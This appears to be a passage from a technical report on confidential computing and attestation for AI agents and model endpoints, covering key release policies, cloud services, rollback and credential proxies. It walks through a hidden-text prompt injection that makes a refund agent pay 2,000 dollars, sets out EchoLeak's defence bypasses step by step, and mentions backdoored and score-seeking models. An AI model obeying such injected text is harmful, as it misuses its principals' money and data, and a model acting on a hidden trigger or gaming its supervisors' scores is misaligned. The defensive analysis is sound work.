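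Staff at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a token format that addresses this. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines an optional field that shows whether all the components are provably bound to each other, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". The hospital should treat a token without this field as "unknown". Under the proposal, the relying party should release secrets only if every component passes and all are bound together. The proposal also assumes that no one adds a GPU later and that GPUs do not share confidential data directly with each other. The second assumption would exclude a large model split across GPUs that exchange data over NVIDIA's own links. The document is still a working draft with no formal standing.

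### Knowing which measurement to expect

The measurement c91f identifies a workload but does not show how it behaves. If the approved agent has a flaw that leaks its payment key, its measurement is still c91f and every check passes. Forough and colleagues note that attestation evidence is only as useful as the relying party's ability to interpret it. Somebody has to examine the code, decide it is acceptable and record its measurement as the reference value.

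A policy can easily leave out the workload measurement. The sample policy that Bartock and colleagues print for their key service requires a TDX machine but names no workload measurement, so a workload written by the operator could satisfy it as long as it ran under TDX. They also write that the policy requires up-to-date firmware, but the printed setting does not enforce this. The policy is only a demonstration, but a team could easily copy it into a live system.

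The retailer builds its own agent, so it can calculate the reference value before deployment. Asad and colleagues mention an open-source tool that does this for SEV-SNP from the firmware, kernel, initial disk image, kernel command line and number of virtual processors. Because the value depends on the number of processors, the retailer may need a new one if it moves the agent to a larger machine.

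The hospital has a harder task because another company wrote its summariser. That company can publish source code and a measurement, but the hospital needs a way to check that the measurement came from that source. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same bytes, and so the same measurement. An auditor can then read the source, build it and compare its measurement with the one in the report. A timestamp in the program, a dependency without a fixed version or a compiler that doesn't always give the same output can make the measurements differ. If the source is secret, the hospital can confirm that the same program runs every day but has to trust the company about what the program does.

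Even with published source, the company could write a special version for one hospital and tell that hospital to expect that version's measurement. A public log of approved releases makes this harder to hide. The log is append-only, so anyone can detect a deleted or changed entry, and clients refuse any measurement that isn't in it. The company would then have to publish the special version where other customers and researchers could see it. The log doesn't stop a bad release, and it is a deterrent only if people read it.

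*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes such a log for a funding agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency would publish a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and supporting software. Applicants could not read the rubric and tailor their proposals to it, but an auditor could confirm that the agency used the version it had committed to. The paper also cites a working service, Microsoft's confidential inference on Azure, whose publicly verifiable policy lists approved versions of the model, software and system prompt.

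AMD offers a shortcut for teams that release new versions often. The workload's owner signs a statement of the expected measurement, and the processor completes the launch only if the workload's measurement matches. The verifier can then accept any workload with the owner's signature instead of keeping a list of measurements. However, anyone who steals the owner's signing key can approve their own code.

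### Code and prompts loaded after measurement

A typical SEV-SNP launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and its command line, the initial disk image and the processor's starting state. It does not cover disks the system mounts later or code it downloads. Suppose the refund agent fetches its system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) from a configuration server. Someone with access to that server could raise the refund limit in the prompt from 50 dollars to 5,000, and the agent's measurement would not change.

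The simplest remedy is to put the prompt inside the measured image, though every edit then requires a new reference value. Alternatively, the measured code can contain a file's hash and load the file only if the hash matches. Linux can do this for a whole disk, checking each block against a single hash when reading the block. A third option is to extend the chain while the system runs. TDX provides four registers for this, and Omega measures models, adapters (small add-ons that customise a model) and policies separately as it loads them.

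None of these methods works for material that nobody can approve in advance. Customers' complaints, search results and the agent's memory of earlier conversations have no reference values, yet they all influence what the model does next. The report therefore still shows c91f after a prompt injection, or after an attacker has exploited a bug in the running program. Hourly attestation would reveal a restart with different code, but usually not an intruder inside the original process.

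### Hidden behaviour in an approved model

Attestation can show which model the hospital is using if measured software hashes the weights when it loads them. NVIDIA's GPU report alone can't show this because it identifies the GPU's firmware and driver, not the model. With the hash, the hospital can detect whether the provider has substituted a cheaper model for the one in the contract.

The hash does not show whether the model is sound. Bicakci points out that a poorly trained model, consistently applied, gives "attestable but poor evaluations". A backdoor is more serious. Suppose someone tampered with the training data so that the summariser leaves out drug allergies whenever a certain phrase appears in a note. This behaviour was already in the weights when the hospital recorded the reference value, and the report is the same whether or not the phrase ever appears. The report also would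 not reveal that a refund agent's model had learned to pursue a high score from its supervisors instead of following the retailer's rules.

Reproducible builds help much less with models than with ordinary software. An auditor can read source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers whose effects no one can reliably work out by inspection. Rebuilding them would mean repeating the training run, which few auditors could afford and which might not produce identical weights. Bodea and colleagues leave this problem outside Omega's scope and assume that once the system has validated a component, the component behaves as its measurement implies.

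Attestation can at least connect a model to its test results. Bicakci describes earlier work on "attestable audits", in which a TEE runs safety tests on a model so that outsiders can verify which tests ran on which model and that nobody changed the scores. The hospital could then require the model that serves its patients to have the same hash as the tested model, which would prevent a provider from testing one model and deploying another. But the tests can miss a backdoor if they never include the trigger phrase.

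### Who runs the verifier

A relying party that uses a verifier can trust the verifier's signature without having to understand every chip maker's certificates and report formats. Whoever controls the verifier can therefore approve any machine, including one with no protection.

If the cloud company runs the verifier, the hospital must again accept the company's word about its own machines. It loses independent evidence, which is a large part of what it wanted from confidential computing. An intruder who had taken over both the host and the verifier could send the notes to an ordinary server and return a positive result. The memory encryption still works if the company is honest, and an administrator who controls the hosts but not the verifier still cannot read the notes.

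A chip maker's verifier requires less new trust, because the hospital already depends on the chip maker for the hardware, but it adds a dependency on an online service. Intel warns that its service will not issue a combined token if NVIDIA's verification service is slow or unavailable, and that a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. An endpoint that must attest before starting could then fail to start. Intel also offers a local verifier for GPU reports, but it still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

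The hospital or the retailer could also run its own verifier. Birkholz and colleagues allow the verifier and the relying party to be the same machine, and open-source tools can perform the checks. The main drawback is maintenance. For example, AMD has changed the layout of the firmware version field on newer processors, so a verifier that reads every report the old way could accept outdated firmware or reject a machine that should pass. The owner also has to update the reference values with each release and raise the minimum firmware version when researchers find new flaws.

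Who controls the reference values matters as much as who controls the verifier. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency that runs the grant evaluation also maintains the list of approved versions, and would prefer an independent custodian such as a regulator. A hospital has the same problem if the verifier is honest but gets its list from the endpoint's provider.

A cloud company can reduce the problem by running its verifier inside a TEE and letting customers attest it. Birkholz and colleagues describe this arrangement, in which the relying party first checks the verifier and then accepts its results about other machines. The customer still has to do the first check itself or have someone other than the cloud company do it. This seems worth the effort for the hospital, which wants to exclude the cloud company. A retailer that mainly fears other tenants or a single rogue administrator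 could reasonably accept the cloud's own verifier, as long as the retailer sets the reference values itself.

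## Releasing secrets only to approved workloads

In attested key release, a key service holds a secret and gives it to a workload only if the workload's attestation meets a list of conditions called the release policy. The refund agent can start on a rented machine without its payment key, prove what it is running and then receive the key, so the image the retailer uploads to the cloud contains no key to copy.

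### Who vouches for a workload

Many companies already keep secrets out of program images, but they rely on the platform to identify the program requesting a secret. In Kubernetes, the control plane does this. It decides which machine runs each program and gives each pod, a group of containers that run together, an identity called a service account. The pod presents that identity to a secrets service, which returns the secrets its policy allows. Cloud roles work in much the same way, with the cloud company vouching for the virtual machine. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2025) describes how workloads on such platforms get credentials without managing long-lived secrets.

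The arrangement fails if the control plane is hostile. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a vendor's account of its own product, points out that the secrets service trusts the control plane to give each pod the right identity. A Kubernetes administrator, or an intruder with that administrator's login, could assign the refund agent's service account to a different program and collect the payment key without reading the agent's memory. Attested release relies on the processor's signature instead, so the control plane can still stop the agent but cannot get the key by assigning the agent's service account to another program.

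Attestation can be too coarse to distinguish between workloads. Confidential AI's Kubernetes variant, C8s, usually attests a whole node (one machine in the cluster), and the launch measurement does not cover containers that start later. Two pods on the same node then have the same attestation, so a policy that checked only the launch measurement would let either pod fetch the other's secrets. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes part of the remedy, in which measured software on the node rejects any container image that is not on a signed list, even if the control plane requests it. The key service can then restrict a secret to one image started with particular arguments.

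### NIST's four stages

NIST draft IR 8320E, by Bartock and colleagues, divides attested key release into four stages. In stage 0, the customer rents a virtual machine with TEE support and prepares the key service's software. Stage 1 sets up the remote attestation service that will check the machine's reports. In stage 2, the customer configures the relying party and decides which code versions and platform states may receive a secret. The key is released in stage 3.

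NIST's prototype, the diabetes-risk model mentioned earlier, shows the full path of one key:

1. A setup script writes a release policy, registers a decryption key with Intel's key broker under that policy and encrypts the model.
2. The workload starts with the encrypted model but no key. It creates an RSA key pair and gets a token from Intel's verifier that contains the public half.
3. The workload sends the token to the key broker, which compares it with the release policy. If everything matches, the broker asks a separate key management system for the model's key. That system applies its own policy.
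4. The broker encrypts the model's key with a new symmetric key, and encrypts the symmetric key with the workload's public key.
5. The workload reverses both steps, decrypts the model inside the TEE and runs it.

In the printed run, the workload receives data for one sample patient, aged 37 with a body mass index of 36.5, returns a high-risk result, and then clears the decrypted model from memory. The released key protects only the model. The patient's data arrive in an ordinary encrypted web request, so a hospital that copied the design would still have to either check the attestation before sending notes or encrypt the notes under a second key with a similar policy.

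The sample policy names no workload measurement, and the prototype takes other shortcuts that would also be dangerous in production. The workload's settings file contains the key broker's administrator password, and the workload does not check the broker's certificate. An attacker on the network could therefore pose as the broker during setup, collect the password and probably use it to write a new policy. The printed addresses also indicate that the broker runs on the same virtual machine as the workload it is supposed to verify. Bartock and colleagues warn against storing secrets in such files, and say that in production an administrator would encrypt the model and register its key before uploading the workload.

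Bartock and colleagues published an initial public draft on 29 May 2026, open for comment until 13 July. It was still at that stage in late August, and no final version appears to have followed.

### The three large clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer attested key release, but the refund agent would get its payment key differently on each.

On AWS, the retailer encrypts the payment key with a key held in AWS KMS, Amazon's key management service, and ships the ciphertext with the agent. The agent, running in a Nitro enclave, asks KMS to decrypt the ciphertext and attaches a signed attestation document. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* explains that the KMS policy can require a particular hash for the whole enclave image, or for a part such as the kernel. If the request has no valid attestation document, the condition fails and KMS denies permission. AWS states that KMS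 encrypts its reply with the public key in the document, so only the enclave can read it. The reply needs this protection because a Nitro enclave has no network connection, so the retailer's main virtual machine has to carry the reply.

Azure's secure key release releases a key directly from the vault. The retailer creates an exportable key with a release policy, and to obtain it the agent needs both an attestation that satisfies the policy and Microsoft's ordinary permission to release keys. According to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, the owner can attach such a policy only to keys, not to stored secrets or certificates. The retailer would therefore encrypt the payment key with a releasable key, and the agent would use the released key to decrypt it.

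Google's Confidential Space runs a container on a hardened system image that Google supplies. Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* describes how the workload presents its attestation token to an identity service, which returns an access token if the attestation token's claims match the data owner's conditions. The agent can then use the access token to read the payment key from a secrets store. Such an access token normally works for anyone who holds it, so the agent has to guard it as carefully as the payment key.

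| Service | What the workload receives | What the policy can name | Who checks the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS with Nitro Enclaves | The decrypted secret, encrypted to the enclave's public key | Hash of the enclave image or its parts, the virtual machine's role or identity | AWS |
| Azure secure key release | A key from the vault | Signer, exact hash, minimum version, machine identity, container policy | Microsoft |
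| Google Confidential Space | An access token for the data owner's resources | Container hash or signer, debug status, support status, start-up settings, project | Google or Intel |

Copying a published example policy can leave a key available to unapproved programs. The first example for confidential virtual machines in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* requires genuine AMD hardware and a machine that meets Azure's rules for confidential virtual machines. It does not identify the workload, so any program in such a machine could get the key if it also had permission to release it. A later example for containers does identify the workload, by requiring the hash of a policy that describes the containers and their configuration.

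The services also differ in which verifiers they accept. Azure's vault accepts results only from Microsoft's attestation service, so a hospital that wanted to exclude Microsoft would have to run its own key service. Google allows a choice of verifiers, including Intel's, but Intel's claim that its verifier "removes Google from the trust boundary" seems too strong. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025), an audit by the security company NCC Group for Google, reports that Intel's verifier downloads the reference values that define a good machine from Google's infrastructure, and that Google signs them. Someone inside Google who could change these values and have them signed could get altered firmware approved, though with Intel's verifier they would also have to get past Intel's records and checks.

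A payment provider could also check the agent directly. Google Cloud can issue attestation tokens for a named outside recipient, with a nonce if the recipient wants one. The agent would then not need a long-lived payment key, but the provider would have to build the check and maintain its own list of approved measurements.

### Workload identity standards

A retailer with one agent and one key service can put the agent's measurement in the release policy. If 50 services each had to recognise the agent, every update to it would mean 50 policy changes. Workload identity standards reduce this work by giving the agent a stable name. One issuer checks the agent and gives it a short-lived credential with that name, and the other services check only the credential.

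SPIFFE is a widely used standard for such names and credentials, and SPIRE is the reference software that issues them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that SPIRE runs a program on each node to check whoever requests a credential, using properties such as the user account, the Kubernetes service account, the hash of the container image and the cloud's description of the machine. This stops a rogue process on the same host from claiming the refund agent's name, but it does not stop the operator of an ordinary host, who controls the system that reports those properties. Someone who distrusts the operator has little reason to trust these checks unless SPIRE's program itself runs inside an attested TEE.

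The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, is writing a broader architecture. In a Confidential Computing Consortium review, *Trustworthy Workload Identity Reference Architecture*, Novak, Deshpande and Birkholz (2025) found that WIMSE assumed a fully trusted hosting environment, which they called incompatible with confidential computing. They proposed that the credential issuer examine attestation results before issuing anything. The July 2026 draft of *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) allows this but does not require it. It lists attestation as one way to set up a credential, alongside methods in which the platform simply provides one. A service that receives a WIMSE credential therefore cannot assume that anyone attested the workload unless it knows the issuer's rules.

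Services also can't tell from a stable name which version of the agent is running. If the issuer keeps approving a faulty version, all 50 services accept it.

### A release policy for the refund agent

The policy below uses the notation and made-up values from the earlier verification example, where the approved agent's measurement was c91f.

```
release payment_key if all of these hold:
    signature leads to the chip maker's root, no certificate revoked
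    measurement = c91f
    firmware_version >= 11
    debug = off
    nonce = issued by this service within 60 seconds, never used before
    report_data = H(nonce || requester's public key)
    environment.project = "refunds-production"
    environment.overrides = none

if released: encrypt payment_key with the requester's public key, log it
otherwise:   refuse, log the reason
```

The two environment lines are needed because identical code can run in different places with different settings. The project line keeps the live payment key out of the retailer's test systems. The cloud company vouches for the project name, so this line restrains the retailer's own staff but not a hostile cloud company. The overrides line blocks an agent if someone has replaced its built-in settings at start-up, and it relies on measured software to report those changes. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*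 describes both checks.

Suppose a developer deletes "debug = off" to test the agent and forgets to put it back. The operator starts the approved agent in debug mode on a TDX machine. The measurement is still c91f, the firmware is recent, the nonce is fresh and the public key belongs to the real agent, so every remaining check passes. The key service encrypts the payment key so that only the agent can decrypt it. The agent decrypts it, and the operator reads it from the agent's memory through the debug interface.

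Pey and colleagues found the same weakness in how customers can configure Confidential Space. They found no major vulnerability in the product itself, but warned that customers might leave one claim out of the policy that gives a workload access to AWS. That claim shows that the system image is a supported production version. If the policy doesn't check it, a workload on a debug image can pass, and debug images allow remote login. An attacker could log in, copy the attestation token and use it from another workload. The auditors listed no existing control against this and recommended clearer guidance.

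Ordinary testing makes the mistake likely. Google Cloud notes that debug images have no support status, so data owners have to remove the support-status check when they test on one. It is safer to leave the production policy unchanged and write a second policy for a test key that cannot be used to move real money.

According to Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a Nitro enclave in debug mode reports zeros for its code measurements, so a policy that requires the exact image rejects it without a separate debug rule. But the values for the virtual machine's role and identity stay the same in debug mode, so a policy that checks only those would accept the debug enclave.

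Removing the overrides line is just as damaging. If the agent reads the payment provider's web address from a setting, the operator can start the approved agent with the address of their own server. The agent then gets the payment key and sends it to that server with the first refund request, even though the hardware has worked as designed and the measurement is correct.

For preventing theft, the freshness check matters mainly when an attacker has the old agent's private key, for example from an unencrypted crash dump. The attacker could then replay last month's report and decrypt today's payment key. Without that private key, the attacker can't use the response to a replayed report, because the key service encrypts the payment key for the old agent.

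The hospital's policy also needs a rule for the GPU. Google Cloud documents a developer mode for NVIDIA GPUs that follows the normal confidential workflow but with the protections disabled. A policy that checked only that a suitable GPU was present would accept a GPU in this mode.

### Updates that change the measurement

A security patch to the agent's kernel changes its measurement, say from c91f to 4d70. If the policy still lists only c91f, the patched agent gets no key when it restarts. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating system updates caused attestation failures on healthy machines. Their system continuously checked running software, so it was more sensitive to updates than a check at launch, but any scheme based on exact hashes has this problem.

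The retailer can avoid it by turning off automatic updates inside the image and treating every patch as a release. Its staff build the new image, compute its measurement, 4d70, and add that to the policy beside c91f. They then replace the running agents and remove c91f. The last step is easy to forget because everything works without it. If c91f stays in the policy, the operator can start the old version and exploit the bug that the patch fixed.

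Approval by signer, as in AMD's shortcut, avoids the policy change because the policy accepts any image signed with the retailer's release key. Someone could steal that key. Old versions, including faulty ones, also still have valid signatures, so a signer rule needs a minimum version number. One of Microsoft's examples for SGX combines the signer, an exact hash and a minimum version. The signer and version checks add little once the policy names an exact hash. A team that wants to avoid policy changes would drop the hash and keep the other two checks.

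Google lets customers combine the methods by approving their own container by exact hash and Google's system image by its support status. An image counts as "latest" for about a month and as "stable" for about six. Google Cloud advises against requiring the latest image for long-running workloads, because a new release could make them fail their next attestation. From 1 April 2027, images will also lose stable status when their six months end. An agent whose policy requires a stable image will then need a new system image at least twice a year.

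Exact hashes seem right for the refund agent. The retailer has one payment key to protect and probably releases a new version every week or two, so approving each new hash adds little work. Signer approval suits a company that deploys many services several times a day, if it guards the release key at least as well as the secrets it can unlock.

### Administrators who can edit the policy

An administrator who can edit the release policy can add the measurement of a program that copies the payment key. An intruder with this administrator's login could therefore steal the key without reading the agent's memory, even if that memory is protected from the cloud operator.

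On AWS, one overlooked permission has the same effect. If the retailer doesn't write a policy for a KMS key, AWS creates one that gives the owning account full access and allows it to let others decrypt. An attestation condition on one grant does not limit the others. Prowler, a security scanning tool, therefore checks that every grant allowing a sensitive operation on such a key has an attestation condition. Without one, an intruder on the agent's parent virtual machine could use the key directly.

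Azure lets the owner mark a release policy as immutable, after which nobody can change it, according to Microsoft's *KeyReleasePolicy interface*. If the policy lists exact hashes, the retailer would have to create a new vault key and encrypt the payment key again for every software release. An immutable policy works better with signer approval and a minimum version, but the holder of the release key then has the power that the policy's editor had before. The minimum version is also fixed, so the retailer would need a new vault key to block a version later found to be faulty.

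*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a design that suits the hospital better. Its key service runs in TEEs and releases the decryption key for each piece of data only to the software versions allowed by the access policy chosen when that data was uploaded. Before uploading, the user's device checks that a public log contains both the policy and the key service's software. As with a log of approved releases, this makes it hard to secretly give one user a looser policy.

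A small team can get part of this protection by requiring two people to approve each policy change and alerting a third. Pey and colleagues suggest multiple approvers for changes to Google's reference values. None of this protects copies of the payment key elsewhere. If an employee pasted the key from the payment provider's website into a chat message before loading it into the key service, the message still contains a working key.

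### Revocation and outages

Removing c91f from the policy stops future releases, but an agent that already has the payment key keeps it. The key service cannot delete the key from the agent's memory, and a hostile operator may ignore a request to shut the machine down, so the retailer has to cancel the key at the payment provider. If the retailer issues a replacement key before removing c91f, the agent can obtain the replacement too.

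Short-lived credentials limit the damage a revoked agent can do. If the agent must attest every hour to renew its credential, it can use the old one for at most an hour after revocation. For this reason, Salowey and colleagues recommend limited lifetimes and automatic renewal for workload credentials. Repeated attestation does not help when the secret has no expiry date. In the network described in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, each machine receives its disk key at boot. A later failed check would reveal a problem, but the machine would still have the key. Similarly, a faulty summariser would still have any patient notes it had already decrypted.

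Short credential lifetimes also make an outage of the key service more serious. A two-hour outage stops every agent that uses hourly credentials, whereas agents using a payment key that lasts for months are affected only if they start during the outage. The service in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* reduces this risk by keeping copies of its keys in several TEEs. It uses Raft, a protocol that keeps the copies consistent and lets the service continue while a majority of them work.

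Some teams will want an emergency copy of the payment key outside the key service. Anyone who can reach that copy can bypass the release policy, so it needs its own protection, such as a safe that two people have to open together. The retailer probably doesn't need an emergency copy, since customers can wait a few hours for a refund. A hospital whose doctors depend on the summaries should plan for them to read the original notes during an outage, which is slower but doesn't require bypassing the policy.

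### Rolling storage back to an older state

Sealed storage is encrypted storage whose key is released only to an approved workload. The refund agent might use it to record which refunds it has paid. The operator cannot read or alter the record but can copy the whole encrypted disk on Monday, let the agent pay a refund on Tuesday, and then restore Monday's copy. The copy is authentic, so it passes every integrity check and the same key decrypts it. The agent then finds no record of Tuesday's refund and may pay it again.

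To detect a rollback, the agent needs a counter that only goes up and that the operator cannot reset. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) point out in *CVM-Store* that confidential virtual machines have no such counter in hardware. SGX had one, but each update took 60 to 250 milliseconds, and heavy use could wear the counter out within days. *CVM-Store* keeps the counter in a separate trusted service. Suppose the agent stores 41 with Monday's record and 42 with Tuesday's, and reports each number to the service. After the rollback, the disk holds 41 but the service holds 42, so the agent knows that the record is old and refuses to continue.

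The counter service must also check the agent's attestation. Otherwise an attacker could present a modified agent as the owner of the record, or attach a valid counter to the wrong workload. CVM-Store therefore uses one attestation to release both the storage keys and the counter's state, which takes about 188 milliseconds in total.

Waiting for the counter after every write is slow, so CVM-Store can group writes into batches. If the machine crashes, an attacker can then roll the storage back to the last completed batch but no further. In tests, the interval between counter updates ranged from 1 to 281 milliseconds, depending on the setting. With encryption, integrity checks and rollback protection on, writing large objects was about 1% slower than on the raw disk, and reading them was 1% to 19% slower.

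The right setting depends on how much harm a lost write would do. The refund agent should record each refund and wait for the counter before it instructs the payment provider, because a single missing record could lead to a second payment. The hospital's endpoint mostly reads a large model that rarely changes, so it can batch its updates. It still needs rollback protection, since an operator could otherwise restore an older model that the hospital had withdrawn because of a backdoor.

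A key service can also be rolled back. If it allows a workload to process certain data only once, an operator who resets its records could get the data processed again. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* describes a system that keeps the usage records and decryption keys in the same replicated database, so nobody can clear the records without also affecting the keys.

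## Protecting an agent's credential and limiting what the agent does with it

Once the key service has released the payment key, the retailer wants to prevent anyone else from copying it and to have the agent use it only for refunds the retailer would approve. A TEE prevents copying as long as its hardware security isn't broken. It does little to control how the agent uses the key, because the agent's next step depends on text that strangers write.

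*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of systems with several agents, lists token theft and the manipulation of an authorized agent as separate threats. In the first, an attacker takes a credential and uses it from somewhere else. In the second, the attacker manipulates an agent that legitimately holds the credential into using it in an unintended way.

### Misusing a protected key

Suppose a customer paid 35 dollars for a kettle, order 48213, and writes to complain about it. Below the complaint, in white text on a white background, she adds what looks like a note from the retailer's staff: a manager has approved a goodwill refund of 2,000 dollars. The retailer's rule that a refund may not exceed the price paid appears only in the system prompt. The attack then takes four steps:

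1. The agent's code adds the whole message to the model's input.
2. The model takes the note as genuine and returns a call to the refund tool with the amount 2,000.
3. The code attaches the payment key and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
4. The payment provider recognises the key and pays.

The key never left the TEE, and the agent's measurement is still c91f. Forough and colleagues trace the problem to where an agent's permissions are written down. An ordinary service enforces permissions at fixed interfaces, but an agent's permissions often exist only as sentences in its prompt and conversation. The model cannot reliably tell a real instruction from a planted one.

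In the confused deputy problem, a program with authority uses it for someone who lacks it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a study of the problem in agent frameworks, cites the 1988 article by Norm Hardy that named it. Hardy's example was a compiler that had permission to write to a protected billing file. A user without that permission specified the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

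*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem with a set R of permitted pairs, each made up of a subject and a resource. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for which

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

For example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent to list everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own administrator access to answer. Having the agent act with the employee's permissions instead of its own would prevent this.

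That remedy does not work for refunds. No customer may draw on the retailer's account, so the condition holds for every refund, including those the retailer owes. The retailer needs a finer rule that ties the agent's authority to the customer's own order, the price paid and any earlier refunds. It also has to enforce the rule outside the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, and that the malicious request arrives inside a document or email rather than as an explicit command. The retailer has no list against which to check the sentences in a complaint, as Hardy's compiler could have checked a file name.

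### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the identifier CVE-2025-32711, allowed an attack of this kind on a production system. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have access to. Researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract internal data just by sending an employee an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past four defences:

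1. Microsoft used a classifier to catch injected instructions. The researchers worded the email as a request to its human reader, and the classifier let it through.
2. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but it missed a style of link that puts the address on a separate line.
3. A link would still have required a click. The email therefore made Copilot include an image whose web address contained the stolen data, and the employee's software fetched the image automatically.
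4. The browser blocked images from unapproved sites. The researchers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, and that service contacted the attacker's server.

The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question that caused it to retrieve the email. Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and both published details in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

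In this scenario, Copilot reads the files with access it is supposed to have, then passes their contents to the attacker, who never obtains a password or token. Running Copilot in a TEE would have hidden the data from whoever controlled the host, but the email would still have worked.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a permission system cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders if its monitor ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends. The Teams service is an example of this limit. The refund agent also has such a destination, because it must be able to reply to customers. An injection could make it include another customer's address in a reply, and a list of approved destinations would not stop that. The retailer can reduce the risk by letting the agent look up only the orders of the customer it is answering.

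A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the stolen data left from the service's own servers, so the victim's network monitoring could miss it. The same monitoring could miss data stolen through an agent in a TEE, and the host cannot inspect the agent's encrypted traffic either. Any check on what the agent sends therefore has to run inside the protected boundary or at the receiving service.

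### Where to keep the credential

The simplest design gives the key to the agent, as in the release policy for measurement c91f. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys. An attacker can use a prompt injection to misuse a key the agent holds, and may also be able to copy the key if the model can run code or read the program's settings. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) warns that a key in a prompt can also end up in generated code and error messages, and any such copy works until the retailer cancels the key.

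A second design moves the key into a proxy, a separate program that stands between the agent and the payment provider. The agent sends a request without a key. The proxy checks the request, signs it or adds the key, and forwards it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes running such a proxy in a container next to each healthcare agent. An intruder who takes over the agent can send requests to the proxy but cannot read the keys. The proxy also limits how often the agent can call a service, which destinations it can reach and how much data it can send.

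Kenney and colleagues tested a version of this proxy that their own company sells. The agent names a connection, such as GitHub, and the proxy adds the key only to requests for that connection's address. In September 2026 they ran 16 probes from inside the agent's sandbox. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, but the key did not appear in the program's environment, in the files they searched, or in requests to three services that echo back what they receive. All 16 probes had the expected security outcome. One connection did not work because its settings put the key in the wrong part of the request, but nothing leaked. The researchers did not test redirects or a compromised destination, both of which an attacker would probably try.

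The same researchers judged that a proxy does much less to prevent misuse. On a scale of 1 to 25, adding the proxy lowered their threat score for pasting a key into a prompt from 25 to 4, for prompt injection from 25 to 12, and for a connection with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. These are the vendor's own judgements, but the pattern is plausible because an agent whose key lets it issue any refund can still do so through a proxy, unless the proxy checks what each request would do.

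For the refund agent, these checks could look like this, with amounts in dollars:

```
forward refund(order, amount) if all of these hold:
    order belongs to the customer who is logged in
    amount <= price paid - earlier refunds
    amount <= 50, or an employee has approved it
    today's refunds + amount <= 2,000
    destination = the card used for the order

otherwise: refuse, log the reason
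```

The proxy has to look up the price, card and earlier refunds in the order database rather than accept them from the agent, because an injection could make the agent supply false ones. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) applies the same principle to web addresses. The software around the model, rather than the model, uses the live encrypted connection to determine which service a request is going to.

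These rules stop the 2,000-dollar refund for the kettle, but the proxy still leaves the agent to decide on refunds within the limits. A customer who falsely claims that the kettle arrived broken can therefore get back 35 dollars. If someone publishes a phrase that persuades the agent every time, the retailer can lose up to 2,000 dollars a day until an employee notices.

The proxy needs its own TEE to hide the key from the operator. Keeping the proxy outside the agent's virtual machine also protects it from bugs in the agent's software. The release policy for the payment key would then name the proxy's measurement instead of c91f. This helps because the retailer may change the agent every week but should rarely need to change the proxy, a small program with five rules. The proxy must also check who is calling, for example by verifying the agent's attestation. Otherwise, an intruder on the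 network could request refunds within the limits.

Researchers have built several versions of this design. *AGAPECert* (2022) describes an earlier system, DelegaTEE, which used TEEs to let an owner lend someone limited use of an account without revealing the login. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) places a router in an attested TEE. A router is a gateway that forwards an agent's requests to several model providers. An ordinary router can read every prompt and alter every answer, and one altered shell command could give an attacker control of a developer's machine. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) keeps the signing key in a separate security chip. *Agent Authenticator* ranks such a chip below a TEE that also isolates and measures the agent's software, because the chip protects the key but leaves the software that uses it exposed to the host.

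A third design gives the agent a new token for each task. For the kettle, the token could permit one refund of up to 35 dollars on order 48213, to the original card, within five minutes. The payment provider would reject an injected request for 2,000 dollars. A thief who copied the token could at most trigger a refund to the customer who bought the kettle.

Many payment providers would have to change their systems to enforce limits this narrow. Otsuka and colleagues note that OAuth, the usual protocol for granting one program access to another, has no standard way to match its permissions to what an agent can do. *Delegation Without Trust* warns of injections that lead an agent to request broader permissions than its task needs, so the retailer also has to keep the model from choosing the token's limits. Ordinary software could set them from the order record when the customer opens a complaint,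 before the model reads it. The service that issues the tokens holds lasting authority, so it needs as much protection as the proxy.

| Design | What an injection might copy | What an injection might do | What the retailer needs |
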